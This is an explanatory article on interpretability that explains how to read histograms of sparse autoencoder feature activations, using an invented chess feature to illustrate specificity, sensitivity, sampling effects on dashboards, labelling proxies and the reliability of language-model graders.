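# Feature activation distribution plots: how to read which texts activate a learned feature

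## What does a plot of a feature's activations show?

An activation distribution plot is a histogram of how strongly a feature, a learned component of a language model, responds across a large body of text. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, use these plots to check a feature's label, which names the one concept it is thought to respond to. For a feature labelled "chess", the plot sorts the responses by strength and colours them by whether the text was about chess.

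### Tokens, vectors and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called an activation vector. The layers add information from earlier tokens, so the same word can have different vectors in different contexts. For example, "bishop" enters the model as the same token in a chess report and a parish newsletter, but its vectors become different as the layers add context.

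Such a vector is hard to interpret one number at a time, because each number belongs to one neuron and most neurons don't track just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, in a very small language model with a single layer and 512 neurons. Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to a single concept is monosemantic.

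The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work because most concepts are absent from most text, so few combinations are in use at once.

Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several different situations. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly in A and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss (the penalty that training reduces) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.69, even though the example involves no superposition.

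### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector

If single neurons are the wrong units, one can look for better ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network that researchers train on activation vectors from a finished model. It rewrites each vector x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Here b is a constant offset, each d is a fixed direction in activation space, and each f(x) is the amount of that direction needed for this token. A feature is one such direction, and f(x) is its activation. There are usually far more features than neurons. The run that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely has 4,096 features for 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized commercial model from Anthropic.

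Training penalises both error in the rebuilt vector and the total activation used to rebuild it. The second penalty drives most activations to exactly zero. In all three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

The part of the SAE that computes activations is the encoder. For feature i it calculates

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

The dot product w_i · x multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. The bias b_i, also learned, raises or lowers that total. ReLU keeps a positive total as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. (Bricken and colleagues subtract another bias from x first, but if you multiply that out you get a formula of the same shape.)

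For example, suppose a feature has the weight vector (3, −1) and a bias of −1, and somebody has labelled it "chess terms".

- At "bishop" in a chess report, the vector is (2.5, 0.3). The total is 7.5 − 0.3 − 1 = 6.2, so the activation is 6.2.
- At "bishop" in a church newsletter, the vector is (1.0, 0.9). The total is 3 − 0.9 − 1 = 1.1, so the feature still fires, weakly.
- At "White", as the first word of a chess report, the vector is (0.5, 1.2). The total is 1.5 − 1.2 − 1 = −0.7, and ReLU makes it zero.

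An activation value measures how much of one feature's direction the SAE uses to rebuild the vector at one token. For a chess feature, the value is not the probability that the text is about chess. A value such as 6.2 also doesn't mean much outside the SAE that produced it, because the scale depends on the model and on how the researchers normalised its activations.

In TopK SAEs, a newer type, only the k highest-scoring features at each token can be active. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) points out that even a feature in the top k can be inactive, because a ReLU then removes any negative scores. Most values are zero, as they are under the plain formula above, but a zero in a TopK SAE can mean that other features outscored this one, whereas under the plain formula it depends only on the feature's own weights and bias.

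This training does not specify chess or any other concept, so features are labeled afterwards. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, which is to collect the texts on which a feature fires and ask a language model what they have in common. The resulting label is a guess, and there may be no single correct label. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* defines a feature as "a candidate unit of analysis rather than a guaranteed semantic concept", which seems right.

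In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) listed the 80 neurons in Gemma-2-2B with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. About 38% of those neurons were on all four lists. For the features of an SAE, the figure fell to about 18%, which is better but still far from zero. The researchers acknowledge that this measure is coarse, because a feature that fires at 10 on nouns and at 50 on verbs counts as shared even though its strength separates the two. That is a reason to look at the whole distribution of activations.

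### The parts of the plot

We can run the invented chess feature from earlier on two short texts, "White castled, then lost a bishop" and "The bishop prayed", which have ten tokens in total. The right-hand column records whether each token is a word used in its chess sense.

| Token | Activation | Chess term? |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | yes |
| castled | 3.1 | yes |
| , | 0 | no |
| then | 0 | no |
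| lost | 0.4 | no |
| a | 0 | no |
| bishop | 6.2 | yes |
| The | 0 | no |
| bishop | 1.1 | no |
| prayed | 0 | no |

The feature fires on four tokens, two of which are chess terms. It misses "White", perhaps because nothing before that word marks the text as chess.

Ten tokens don't make a histogram. Suppose instead that the text runs to a million tokens, of which 1,000 are chess terms, and that the feature fires on 800. Written out as a table, the plot might look like this:

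| Activation | Tokens | Chess terms | Other | Share chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 2 | 300 | 130 | 170 | 43% |
| 2 to 4 | 220 | 195 | 25 | 89% |
| 4 to 6 | 170 | 165 | 5 | 97% |
| 6 to 8 | 110 | 110 | 0 | 100% |

**The horizontal axis** is activation strength, from just above zero to the largest value the feature reached in the text. Each row of the table is one bar on this axis (real plots have many more bars).

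**The vertical axis** shows the number of tokens whose activation falls within each bar's range. Because it counts tokens rather than documents, a single long article about chess can contribute dozens of tokens.

**The colours** divide each bar by concept label. In the lowest bar here, 130 tokens would have the chess colour and 170 the other colour. The labels must come from a source other than the feature itself, usually a computed score or a language model's rating. Some plots use more than two colours. For example, Fereidouni and colleagues plot activations on news stories with one colour each for world, sports, business and science.

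**The sample texts** sit beside the ranges they come from. A line of commentary on a chess game might appear next to the top bar, and "The bishop prayed" next to the bottom one. The samples let a reader see what the off-concept firings are, since the colours show only how many there are. Readers can also use the samples to check the colours, because a labelling rule can be wrong about a token.

The plot leaves out tokens with zero activation. In the example, 999,200 of the million tokens have an activation of exactly zero. A bar for them would be over 3,000 times as tall as the tallest bar in the table, so the other bars would be too short to read. Templeton and colleagues leave zeros out of their plots for this reason, and readers should assume other plots do the same unless the caption indicates otherwise.

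The invented feature has a feature density of 0.08%, meaning it is active on that fraction of all tokens, which is not unusually low. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, lists a density of 0.003% for one feature that promotes the word "dashboard" and its variants. The page's sample has 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, a little over three million tokens. At that density, the feature would be active on only about a hundred of them, and the histogram would show only those hundred activations.

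### Specificity and sensitivity

The same million tokens fit into a two-by-two table, if we ignore strength and ask only whether the feature is on:

| | Chess term | Not a chess term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Feature off | 400 | 998,800 | 999,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

In this literature, specificity is the share of the feature's firings on which the concept is present. In the top row, that is 600 out of 800, or 75%. Sensitivity is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires. In the first column, that is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. Bricken and colleagues describe a feature as specific if "when the feature is on the context is usually present", and as sensitive if the context usually turns the feature on.

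"Sensitivity" means the same thing in interpretability as in medical statistics, but "specificity" has a different meaning in each. In medical statistics, specificity is the true-negative rate, the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. Interpretability researchers use the word for what statisticians call precision, or positive predictive value. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* writes Anthropic's version as p(feature is relevant | feature activates).

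The difference is large when the concept is rare. The chess feature's true-negative rate is 998,800 out of 999,000, or 99.98%. A useless feature that fired on 800 tokens, none of them related to chess, would have a precision of 0% but a true-negative rate of 99.92%. That rate is so high because almost none of the text is about chess and almost any feature is off almost all the time.

A better comparison for the 75% is the base rate, the fraction of all tokens that belong to the concept, which is 0.1% here. If the feature fired on tokens at random, about 0.1% of its firings would be on chess terms, so 75% is about 750 times the rate expected by chance.

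A feature's measured sensitivity depends on how its concept is labelled. A feature that fires only on chess openings will look insensitive if its label is "chess" and much more sensitive if its label is "chess openings". Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this problem by defining sensitivity without a label, as the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to the ones that already activate it.

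The histogram uses only the top row of the two-by-two table. It omits the zero bar, which would contain the 400 missed chess terms and everything else on which the feature is inactive. So it can show only specificity, which is how often the concept is present when the feature is on. Unlike the single figure of 75%, it shows this separately at each activation strength. In the example, the share of chess terms rises from 43% in the lowest range to 100% in the highest.

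Bricken and colleagues took particular care over specificity because they consider it the more important property for ruling out polysemanticity. A polysemantic neuron fires on plainly unrelated things, so if nearly all of a feature's firings are on one rare concept, few are left for a second. The chess feature has 200 off-concept firings, 170 of them in the lowest range, and readers need the sample texts to find out what they are. The label needs a small correction if they are on church bishops and medieval castles, but it omits a major part of what the feature responds to if they are on Korean text.

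## How is the plot built from a corpus?

To build the plot, researchers run the model over a large body of text, record how strongly the feature fires on each token, and count the results. Each step involves a choice that can change how the feature looks.

### From text to histogram

To build the plot, Bricken and colleagues first took 100 million tokens from the Pile, a public text collection on which they had also trained their model. They took only 10 tokens from each context (a stretch of text the model processes at once), so about ten million contexts contributed. This limit is useful because neighbouring tokens are often about the same thing. Without it, one long report on a chess tournament could supply hundreds of a chess feature's firings.

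The model has to process each context in full, even if the researchers keep only ten tokens from it, because the vector at each token depends on the tokens before it. The SAE's encoder then turns each vector into activations for all the features at once. For the 4,096 features of the run that Bricken and colleagues call A/1, 100 million tokens give about 410 billion activations, nearly all zero. Plotting software therefore works in batches. The example code for *SAEDashboard* (Decode Research, 2024), an open-source tool, handles 64 features and 256 tokens at a time.

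The histogram leaves out zero activations, but computing the feature density requires a count of them.

The next step is to divide the range from zero to the largest activation into slices. There are usually two sets, narrow slices for the bars and wider ones for the sample texts. Bricken and colleagues used 11 evenly spaced slices for the texts and called them activation intervals. For the invented chess feature, whose activations go up to 8, each interval would be about 0.7 wide.

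Finally, the researchers draw texts at random from each interval. Bricken and colleagues show each chosen token in a nine-token snippet, with four tokens on either side. This is often enough to recognise a language or a piece of code, but it can hide the reason a feature fired. "He then moved the bishop over to the left" could come from a chess report or a story about a cathedral, and the sentence that settles it may be thirty tokens earlier, within the model's context but outside the snippet. Neuronpedia has separate "Snippet" and "Full" settings, and the longer view is worth checking before one calls a firing a mistake.

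Drawing the same number of texts from every interval also overrepresents strong activations. Someone who read ten texts from each of the four ranges in the chess table would find that about 82% of them were on chess terms, although the true figure is 75%. The sample overestimates the share because the lowest range has the most tokens and the smallest share on chess terms, but supplies only a quarter of the texts.

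### What the size of the sample changes

Bricken and colleagues report that their features typically have densities between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶. A feature at the bottom of that range fires on one token in a million, or about 100 times in their sample. Many public dashboards (web pages with the plots and statistics for one feature) use far less text. The table compares the 2023 sample with five Neuronpedia dashboards for different models.

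| Plot | Sample | Total tokens | Corpus | Expected firings at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, one-layer model | 10 tokens from each context | 100 million | the Pile | 100 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 Small | 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens | 3.1 million | OpenWebText | 3 |
| Neuronpedia, Llama 3.1 8B | 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens | 3.1 million | SlimPajama | 3 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens | 4.7 million | the Pile | 5 |
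| Neuronpedia, Qwen3 4B | 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens | 2.1 million | the Pile | 2 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 3 12B | 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens | 122 million | chat transcripts | 122 |

Three firings are too few to show how a feature's activations are distributed. The histogram would have at most three bars, and a feature with half its firings off-concept would still look perfectly clean one time in eight, because all three tokens would happen to be on-concept. There is also about a 4% chance that a feature with this density would not fire at all in 3.1 million tokens, leaving the dashboard with nothing to plot.

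Both of those figures treat firings as independent, which is optimistic because a feature that fires on one token of a chess report will probably fire on several more. Three firings may well come from a single prompt, so the number of separate texts matters as well as the number of tokens. The Gemma 3 dashboard has slightly more tokens than the 2023 sample, but they come from 238,145 prompts, about a fortieth of the ten million contexts that Bricken and colleagues drew on. For a rare topic, I expect the older sample to be more varied.

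Prompt length also matters. If a feature responds to something that only becomes clear after 300 tokens, such as a contradiction between two parts of a document, it can't fire for that reason in a 128-token prompt.

Density also depends on which corpus the sample comes from. Neuronpedia lists a density of 0.014% for a GPT-2 Small feature labelled "words related to the Arabic language" and 0.004% for a Llama feature labelled "various forms of the Arabic script". On samples of 3.1 million tokens, these would be about 440 and 125 firings. These densities don't show that the Llama feature is narrower, because the corpora, the models and apparently the concepts are different. On a corpus of Arabic newspapers, the order could easily reverse.

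### What current dashboards contain

Dashboards look alike partly because they share an origin. *SAEDashboard* is adapted from an earlier tool by Callum McDougall, and its developers originally set out to replicate Anthropic's published visualisations. It has a component that prepares data for Neuronpedia. According to *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to the site, a feature's page shows basic statistics, the texts with the highest activations, and the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. Visitors can also enter their own text to see whether the feature fires on it, which is a quick way to test a label on cases missing from the sample.

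These pages usually lack the concept colours. Someone studying one chess feature can write a rule for recognising chess terms, but nobody writes such rules by hand for every feature on a site with over 50 million searchable features and other vectors. The dashboard histogram therefore shows activation strengths but not which firings fit the label, so the reader has to judge that from the texts.

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and related networks for its Gemma 3 models, on Neuronpedia in December 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen Scope followed in May 2026. The Gemma Scope 2 dashboards use samples of chat transcripts, which suit a model trained for conversation but may contain little text that activates a feature for legal contracts or source code. One page for an older Qwen model lists its dataset only as "Various", so readers can't tell which text the density was measured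 on.

Rounding can also hide whether a feature fires at all. Neuronpedia lists one Gemma 3 feature with a density of 0.000% and the automatically generated label "high density, focus, risk". Another has the same density and the label "Alpine.js, Filament, OpenAPI version". If the site rounds to the nearest thousandth of a percent, 0.000% means fewer than five tokens in a million. In a sample of 122 million tokens, that could be anywhere from zero to about 600 firings. A histogram of 600 firings can be informative, so readers should look for the activating texts before dismissing such a feature or trusting its label.

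### Bins, counts and shares

The same activations can look quite different depending on how they are divided into bars. Most of these plots use bars of equal width, as in the chess table, where each row covers two units of activation. Quantile bars instead each hold the same number of tokens. With four bars and 800 firings, each bar would hold 200 tokens, and the top one would run from about 4.9 to 8, assuming the tokens are spread evenly within each row of the table.

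The share of chess terms is about equally reliable in each quantile bar. With equal widths, the top bars of a real plot may have only two or three tokens each, so their colours are mostly due to chance. But if the vertical axis counts tokens, quantile bars all have the same height, and the reader has to work out the shape of the distribution from the positions of the boundaries. Quantiles also merge the rare, very strong activations with the merely strong ones. I think equal widths are the better default, provided the counts are visible.

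There may be tens of thousands of weak activations and only a handful of strong ones, so the strong ones are invisible on a linear count axis. A logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the count by ten, makes them visible.

Stacked colours don't work on a log axis, because the share of a bar that each colour fills depends on which colour is at the bottom. For example, the lowest bar of the chess plot has 130 chess terms and 170 other tokens, so chess makes up 43% of it. On a log axis that starts at 1, the height of a bar is proportional to the logarithm of its count, so the full bar of 300 has a height of 2.48. If the chess colour is at the bottom, it reaches log₁₀ 130, or 2.11, and fills 85% of the bar. If the other colour is at the bottom, it reaches 2.23, and chess fills only the remaining 10%. On a log axis, the two groups should be drawn as separate outlines instead.

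Another option is to stretch every bar to the same height, so that the colours sum to 100% in each. This shows most clearly how the share of on-concept tokens changes with strength, but it hides how many tokens each bar contains. A top bar with 110 chess terms out of 110 looks the same as one with two out of two, and a feature that was wrong half the time would get two out of two one time in four. A row of counts under the bars or a small ordinary histogram beside the plot fixes this.

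### Tokens or whole texts

So far each entry in the histogram has been a token. Some plots instead use one entry per text, usually the feature's highest activation in that text. In the earlier example, "White castled, then lost a bishop" had activations of 3.1, 0.4 and 6.2, and "The bishop prayed" had one of 1.1. Counting by text reduces these four entries to two, 6.2 and 1.1, and removes the stray activation on "lost".

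Taking the maximum therefore moves the histogram to the right and removes many weak activations. It also changes density from a share of tokens to a share of texts. The feature is active on four of the ten tokens (40%) but on both texts (100%). The concept label must also change, from "this token is a chess term" to "this text is about chess". A person who wants to find documents about chess will probably care more about the per-text plot, while someone who wants to know what the feature responds to needs the per-token plot.

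A list of top examples can repeat a text or image if it is ranked by individual tokens or patches. The documentation for OSU NLP Group's *Module saev.visuals*, a tool that applies SAEs to images, warns that its list of top images may contain duplicates. The software ranks images by their most active patch, and an image with several very active patches can appear more than once. A list of top tokens can likewise draw many examples from one text, and ten examples from one article are much weaker evidence for a label than ten from different articles.

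### The scale of the horizontal axis

An activation has no natural unit, because doubling the length of a feature's direction d and halving its activation f leaves the rebuilt vector unchanged. An SAE could therefore reduce its training penalty on activations just by making every d longer and every f smaller.

Researchers prevent this in two ways. Bricken and colleagues fix the length of every direction at 1. The course notes *Sparse Autoencoders* describe the other way, which is to let the lengths vary and penalise f multiplied by the length of d. This product stays the same when one factor grows and the other shrinks to match. It is also the sensible number to plot for this type of SAE, and the example code for *SAEDashboard* makes this adjustment before it collects any activations. If the chess feature's direction had a length of 2, its activation of 6.2 on "bishop" would appear as 12.4.

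Within a single feature, the adjustment multiplies every value by the same constant, so the histogram's shape and colours don't change. The adjustment matters when someone compares two features or applies one cutoff, such as "above 5", to every feature.

It's also common to divide activations by the largest one observed, so that every feature's scale runs from 0 to 1. This makes plots easy to compare, but the largest activation depends on the sample. Suppose each extra unit of strength halves the number of tokens that reach it. A sample of 100 million tokens is about 32 (2⁵) times as large as one of 3.1 million, so its maximum should be about five units higher. If the chess feature reached 8 in the smaller sample, it would reach about 13 in the larger one. The activation of 6.2 on "bishop" would fall from 78% of the maximum to 48%, although neither the model nor the SAE had changed.

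Activation intervals have the same problem, because their boundaries are also fractions of the maximum. With a maximum of 8, the church bishop at 1.1 is in the second-lowest of 11 intervals. With a maximum of 13, it is in the lowest. If a single token had an activation of 40, every other firing of the chess feature would be in the bottom fifth of the axis, and most of the intervals would be empty. Printing the maximum and the token count in the caption helps, and I would also keep the raw activations on the axis.

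### The feature density histogram

Papers on SAEs often also include a feature density histogram, which looks similar but shows how density varies across features. It has one entry per feature, and its horizontal axis is density, usually on a log scale. The invented chess feature, which contributes 800 entries to its own activation distribution plot, is a single entry at 0.08% in the density histogram for its SAE.

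A tall bar on the left of an activation distribution plot means that one feature often fires weakly, while in a density histogram it means that many features rarely fire. The density histogram doesn't show how strongly those features fire or on what.

Researchers use density histograms mainly to judge an SAE's training. Bricken and colleagues looked at how many features each run had found and how rare the rarest were. In several runs, the histogram had two humps. In run A/16, one was around 10⁻⁵ and the other around 10⁻⁷, or one token in ten million. They report that almost all the features in the denser group were interpretable and almost none in the sparser group, which they call the ultralow density cluster, though they describe this as anecdotal. They think the cluster is a by-product of how the SAE was trained, not a property of the language model.

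In run A/1, 168 of the 4,096 features were dead, meaning that they fired on none of the 100 million tokens. Another 292 were ultralow density, which for this run meant that they fired on less than one token in a million and had other unusual properties. Bricken and colleagues left both groups, about 11% of the features, out of their later analyses, so any claim about the typical feature in A/1 applies only to the other 3,636.

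Whether a feature counts as dead depends on the sample. A feature that fires on one token in ten million should fire about ten times in 100 million tokens, but it would have roughly a 73% chance of never firing in a dashboard's 3.1 million, and so looking dead. The cutoff for ultralow density is also a choice. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, repeated the work on a different one-layer model, and Bricken and colleagues published his comment with their paper. He set his cutoff at 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher than theirs. He found no dead features, but more than half of his features were below the cutoff.

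Nanda also found that nearly all of these rare features had almost the same encoder weights, and that 95% of them fired on one particular input. He couldn't work out what they responded to. Their activation plots would probably share many texts, so a pattern that looks interpretable shouldn't count as a new discovery each time it appears in another plot.

Dead features waste an SAE's capacity, so researchers try to revive them during training. At four points in training, Bricken and colleagues looked for features that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors. They reset each one to point towards an input that the SAE was reconstructing badly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that other changes to training leave few dead features, even in its largest SAEs. These methods make empty plots less common, but a feature that fires only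 a few times in a hundred million tokens still has a nearly empty plot, even though it isn't dead.

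## How are activating texts sorted into on-concept and off-concept?

The concept labels that determine a plot's colours come from people reading the texts, a formula scoring them, or a language model grading them.

### Labels by hand

A person can label texts by hand for almost any concept, including concepts that nobody could turn into a formula. For example, researchers hand-labelled images for a curve detector in a vision model. Only the tokens that activate the feature need labels, which for the invented chess feature means 800 tokens instead of a million.

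Even so, many studies label only the inputs that activate a neuron or feature most strongly, leaving weaker activations unlabeled. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes this to cost, since labels on other inputs wouldn't change the score those studies report. The paper calls this score "recall", but it corresponds to what the SAE papers call specificity.

Human labelers also make mistakes. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested paid workers on five neurons from an image-recognition network, chosen for their clear concepts, such as "lizard". Nine workers labeled each of 300 images, and they were wrong about 13% of the time.

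Suppose the labels for the chess feature had the same error rate in both directions. In the top bar, where all 110 tokens are really chess terms, about 14 would be the wrong colour. Across the whole corpus, workers would correctly mark about 870 chess terms but wrongly mark about 130,000 other tokens as chess terms. This is why Oikarinen and colleagues warn that even a small error rate can ruin results for a rare concept.

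Having several workers label each text reduces errors. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is wrong only 4.6% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues get more accurate labels with Bayes' rule, which also takes into account how common the concept is. If the starting probability is 1%, two "yes" votes out of three leave only a 6% chance that the concept is present, yet a majority vote would accept it. Among the chess feature's firings, 75% are on chess terms, so the same votes give a 95% chance. But labels that use this 75% as the starting probability are no longer independent of the feature.

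For the same reason, the person labelling the texts shouldn't see how strongly the feature fired. Bricken and colleagues used a blinded annotator for a related task, scoring how interpretable features and neurons are. He scored 412 activation intervals across 162 features and neurons, and they call even that small number labour intensive.

### Computed proxies

A proxy is a score that a computer can calculate for every token, so it scales to millions of them. Bricken and colleagues wrote proxies for four features, which respond to Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data, such as images, with 64 ordinary characters). The score for a string s is a log-likelihood ratio:

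log( P(s | concept) / P(s) )

P(s | concept) is the probability of the string in text that belongs to the concept, and P(s) is its probability in the corpus as a whole. A positive score means the string is more probable in the concept's text than in the whole corpus.

Bricken and colleagues estimate P(s) with a unigram model, which multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in the string and ignores their order. Their base64 model treats the string as random characters, with a probability of 1/64 for each of the 64 allowed characters and 10⁻¹⁰ for any other. The DNA model works the same way, with a probability of 1/4 each for A, T, C and G.

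In an invented example, a string has two tokens of two characters each. All four characters are allowed in base64, and each token makes up 10⁻⁵ of the corpus.

- P(s) = 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰
- P(s | base64) = (1/64)⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸
- The ratio is about 600, and its natural logarithm is about 6.4.

Ordinary words are made of allowed characters too, but they are common in the corpus, which lowers their score. If "the" makes up 3% of tokens, its score is about −9.0.

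Since activations also depend on earlier tokens, Bricken and colleagues calculate the score for several strings that all end at the current token but start at different points, and keep the highest. Suppose "the" comes just before the two invented tokens, and ignore the spaces:

| String ending at the second base64 token | Score |
|---|---|
| second base64 token only | 3.2 |
| both base64 tokens | 6.4 |
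| "the" and both base64 tokens | −2.6 |

The token gets a score of 6.4. Without the maximum, a base64 string would get a low score just because it followed an English sentence.

Scripts such as Arabic need a different method, because the probability of a string in Arabic text is hard to write down. It is easy, however, to check whether a character is Arabic. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, puts Arabic characters in blocks of their own. Bricken and colleagues use this with Bayes' rule:

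P(s | Arabic) = P(Arabic | s) · P(s) / P(Arabic)

Dividing by P(s) leaves P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic), and the score is the natural log of this ratio. P(Arabic | s) is 1 if every character in the string is Arabic and 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. About 0.13% of the training tokens are Arabic, so the score is about 6.6 in the first case and −16.4 in the second. When a token is only a fragment of a character, the researchers sample places where the fragment occurs and count how often it is part of Arabic text.

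A string with a score above zero can still be unlikely to belong to the concept, because that probability is the ratio multiplied by the concept's base rate. If one token in 10,000 were base64, the invented string with its ratio of 600 would have about a 6% chance of being base64. A cutoff at zero is therefore lenient for rare concepts. This leniency matters less for DNA, where Bricken and colleagues found that the scores fall into two groups, so they labelled tokens by the sign of the score.

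### Where the proxies go wrong

The DNA proxy is too narrow because it allows only the four letters, and people often write DNA in groups of three separated by spaces, as in "TGG AGT". Suppose each of these two groups is one token that makes up 10⁻⁶ of the corpus. Without the space, the score would be about 19.3. If the space has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, as disallowed characters do in the base64 model, the score falls to −3.7 and the token gets the off-concept colour.

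Bricken and colleagues checked random examples where the feature and the proxy disagreed. In all but two, the feature was indicating a DNA sequence that the proxy's strict alphabet excluded. In one example, the feature fired on the punctuation in "5'-TCT". Those marks aren't DNA, but DNA usually follows them, and turning the feature off made the model worse at predicting it. The plot has a lot of off-concept colour among the weaker activations, and much of it seems to come from errors in the proxy. The correlation between the proxy and the feature is still high, at 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match).

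The base64 proxy has the opposite problem. Its correlation with the feature is only 0.38, which Bricken and colleagues think is mostly because the proxy is too broad. Hexadecimal strings, which use only the digits and the letters A to F, get high scores because all their characters are allowed in base64 and the strings are rare in ordinary text, but a different feature responds to them. A model of random hexadecimal would give each character a probability of 1/16, making a four-character string 256 times as probable as the base64 model does. The proxy doesn't account for this because it compares base64 only with the corpus as a whole. The SAE also divides base64 itself among several features, which probably lowers the correlation further.

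A broad proxy is more likely than a narrow one to mislead readers of a plot. If the base64 feature fired on hexadecimal, a broad proxy would give those firings the on-concept colour, and readers would have no reason to check them. A narrow proxy gives correct firings the off-concept colour, but readers who check the sample texts will find them.

The Unicode method counts the spaces, commas and full stops in Hebrew text as non-Hebrew because other languages share them. Taking the maximum over starting points doesn't correct this at a comma, since every candidate string ends with the comma, but the score is positive again at the next Hebrew word. Bricken and colleagues attribute much of the off-concept colour at strong activations to these shared characters. The correlation is 0.55, and it may be lower partly because a second feature handles fragments of Hebrew characters. A simple fix for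 the colours would be to give punctuation the label of the words around it.

### Grading by a language model

Proxies work for concepts that consist of particular characters, but there is no such formula for recognizing sarcasm or telling a bishop in chess from a bishop in a church. Templeton and colleagues therefore asked Claude 3 Opus to grade roughly 1,000 activations of each of their Claude 3 Sonnet features, on a scale from 0 to 3, by how well the text matched the feature's description. The table shows invented examples for a feature described as "chess".

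| Grade | Meaning | Example of a highlighted token |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The description cleanly identifies the activating text. | "bishop" in a report on a game |
| 2 | The description is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the context near it. | "lost" in "White castled, then lost a bishop" |
| 1 | The description is related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text. | "Tuesday", several paragraphs after a mention of a chess club |
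| 0 | The description is irrelevant throughout the context. | "bishop" in a parish newsletter |

Grade 2 covers both a highlighted word with a loose connection to chess and an unrelated word next to a chess term. Such words count as on-concept or off-concept depending on the cutoff. Templeton and colleagues avoid choosing a cutoff by plotting how often each of the four grades occurs at each activation level.

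They chose features with straightforward descriptions to make the grading more reliable, and checked some of the grades by hand. They don't report an error rate, so evidence of how reliable such graders are has to come from other sources.

### How reliable are model graders?

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used a similar scale, with 0 for absent, 1 for partly expressed and 2 for clearly expressed. With GPT-4o's grades as the reference, the cheaper GPT-4o mini gave the same grade to 93.4% of the texts graded 0 and 79.3% of those graded 2, but only 44.8% of those graded 1. Both models are old now, and agreement between them doesn't show that either is right, but borderline texts are probably hard for newer graders too.

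Puri and colleagues discard texts graded 1 before calculating their scores. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes features in a structured language, does the same. GPT-4o graded 24,766 texts as 1 and 19,716 as 2, so this removes more than half of the texts with any trace of the concept. In a plot, texts graded 1 would be better shown in a third colour, especially since many of them may be weak activations.

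A grader can also be too generous. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and a panel of three psychologists judged the same 723 candidate features. The model accepted 286, the psychologists accepted 138, and 103 were accepted by both. So the model found about three-quarters of the features the psychologists accepted, but they rejected nearly two-thirds of the features it accepted. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls this agreeableness bias, meaning that model judges usually recognise correct answers but often accept wrong ones too. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that the judges in that research rejected fewer than 25% of the wrong outputs.

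Those judges assessed other models' outputs, and graders may do much better on activating texts. The table shows how such a bias would affect a plot. It gives the share of the chess feature's firings that would get the chess colour if labellers made random errors 13% of the time, and the share if a lenient grader accepted every chess term and 75% of everything else.

| Activation | True share | Random errors | Lenient grader |
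|---|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 2 | 43% | 45% | 86% |
| 2 to 4 | 89% | 79% | 97% |
| 4 to 6 | 97% | 85% | 99% |
| 6 to 8 | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| All firings | 75% | 69% | 94% |

Random grading errors make strong activations look less on-concept than they are. A lenient grader barely changes the results for strong activations, but it labels most of the weak off-concept activations as on-concept.

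Some recent results are more encouraging. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol, judged hypotheses about the effects and functions of 250 features. They agreed on 87.1% of one set of pass-or-fail decisions and 80.4% of the other. On a separate sample of 40 features, the automated decisions matched one human annotator's on 95% and the other's on 92.5%, and the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. However, judging these hypotheses is a different task from labeling activating texts, and 40 features is a small sample.

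Raters can also agree on most single decisions but agree less closely on the scores of whole features. In a user study for *C²R* (2026), a method of training SAEs, GPT-5-mini matched human predictions of when a feature would be active 97.3% of the time, but the feature scores correlated at only 0.74. Each of the three annotators made 450 predictions about 30 features, or 15 per feature on average, so one different answer would change a feature's score by about seven percentage points. If most features have similar scores, a few such answers are enough to change their ranking.

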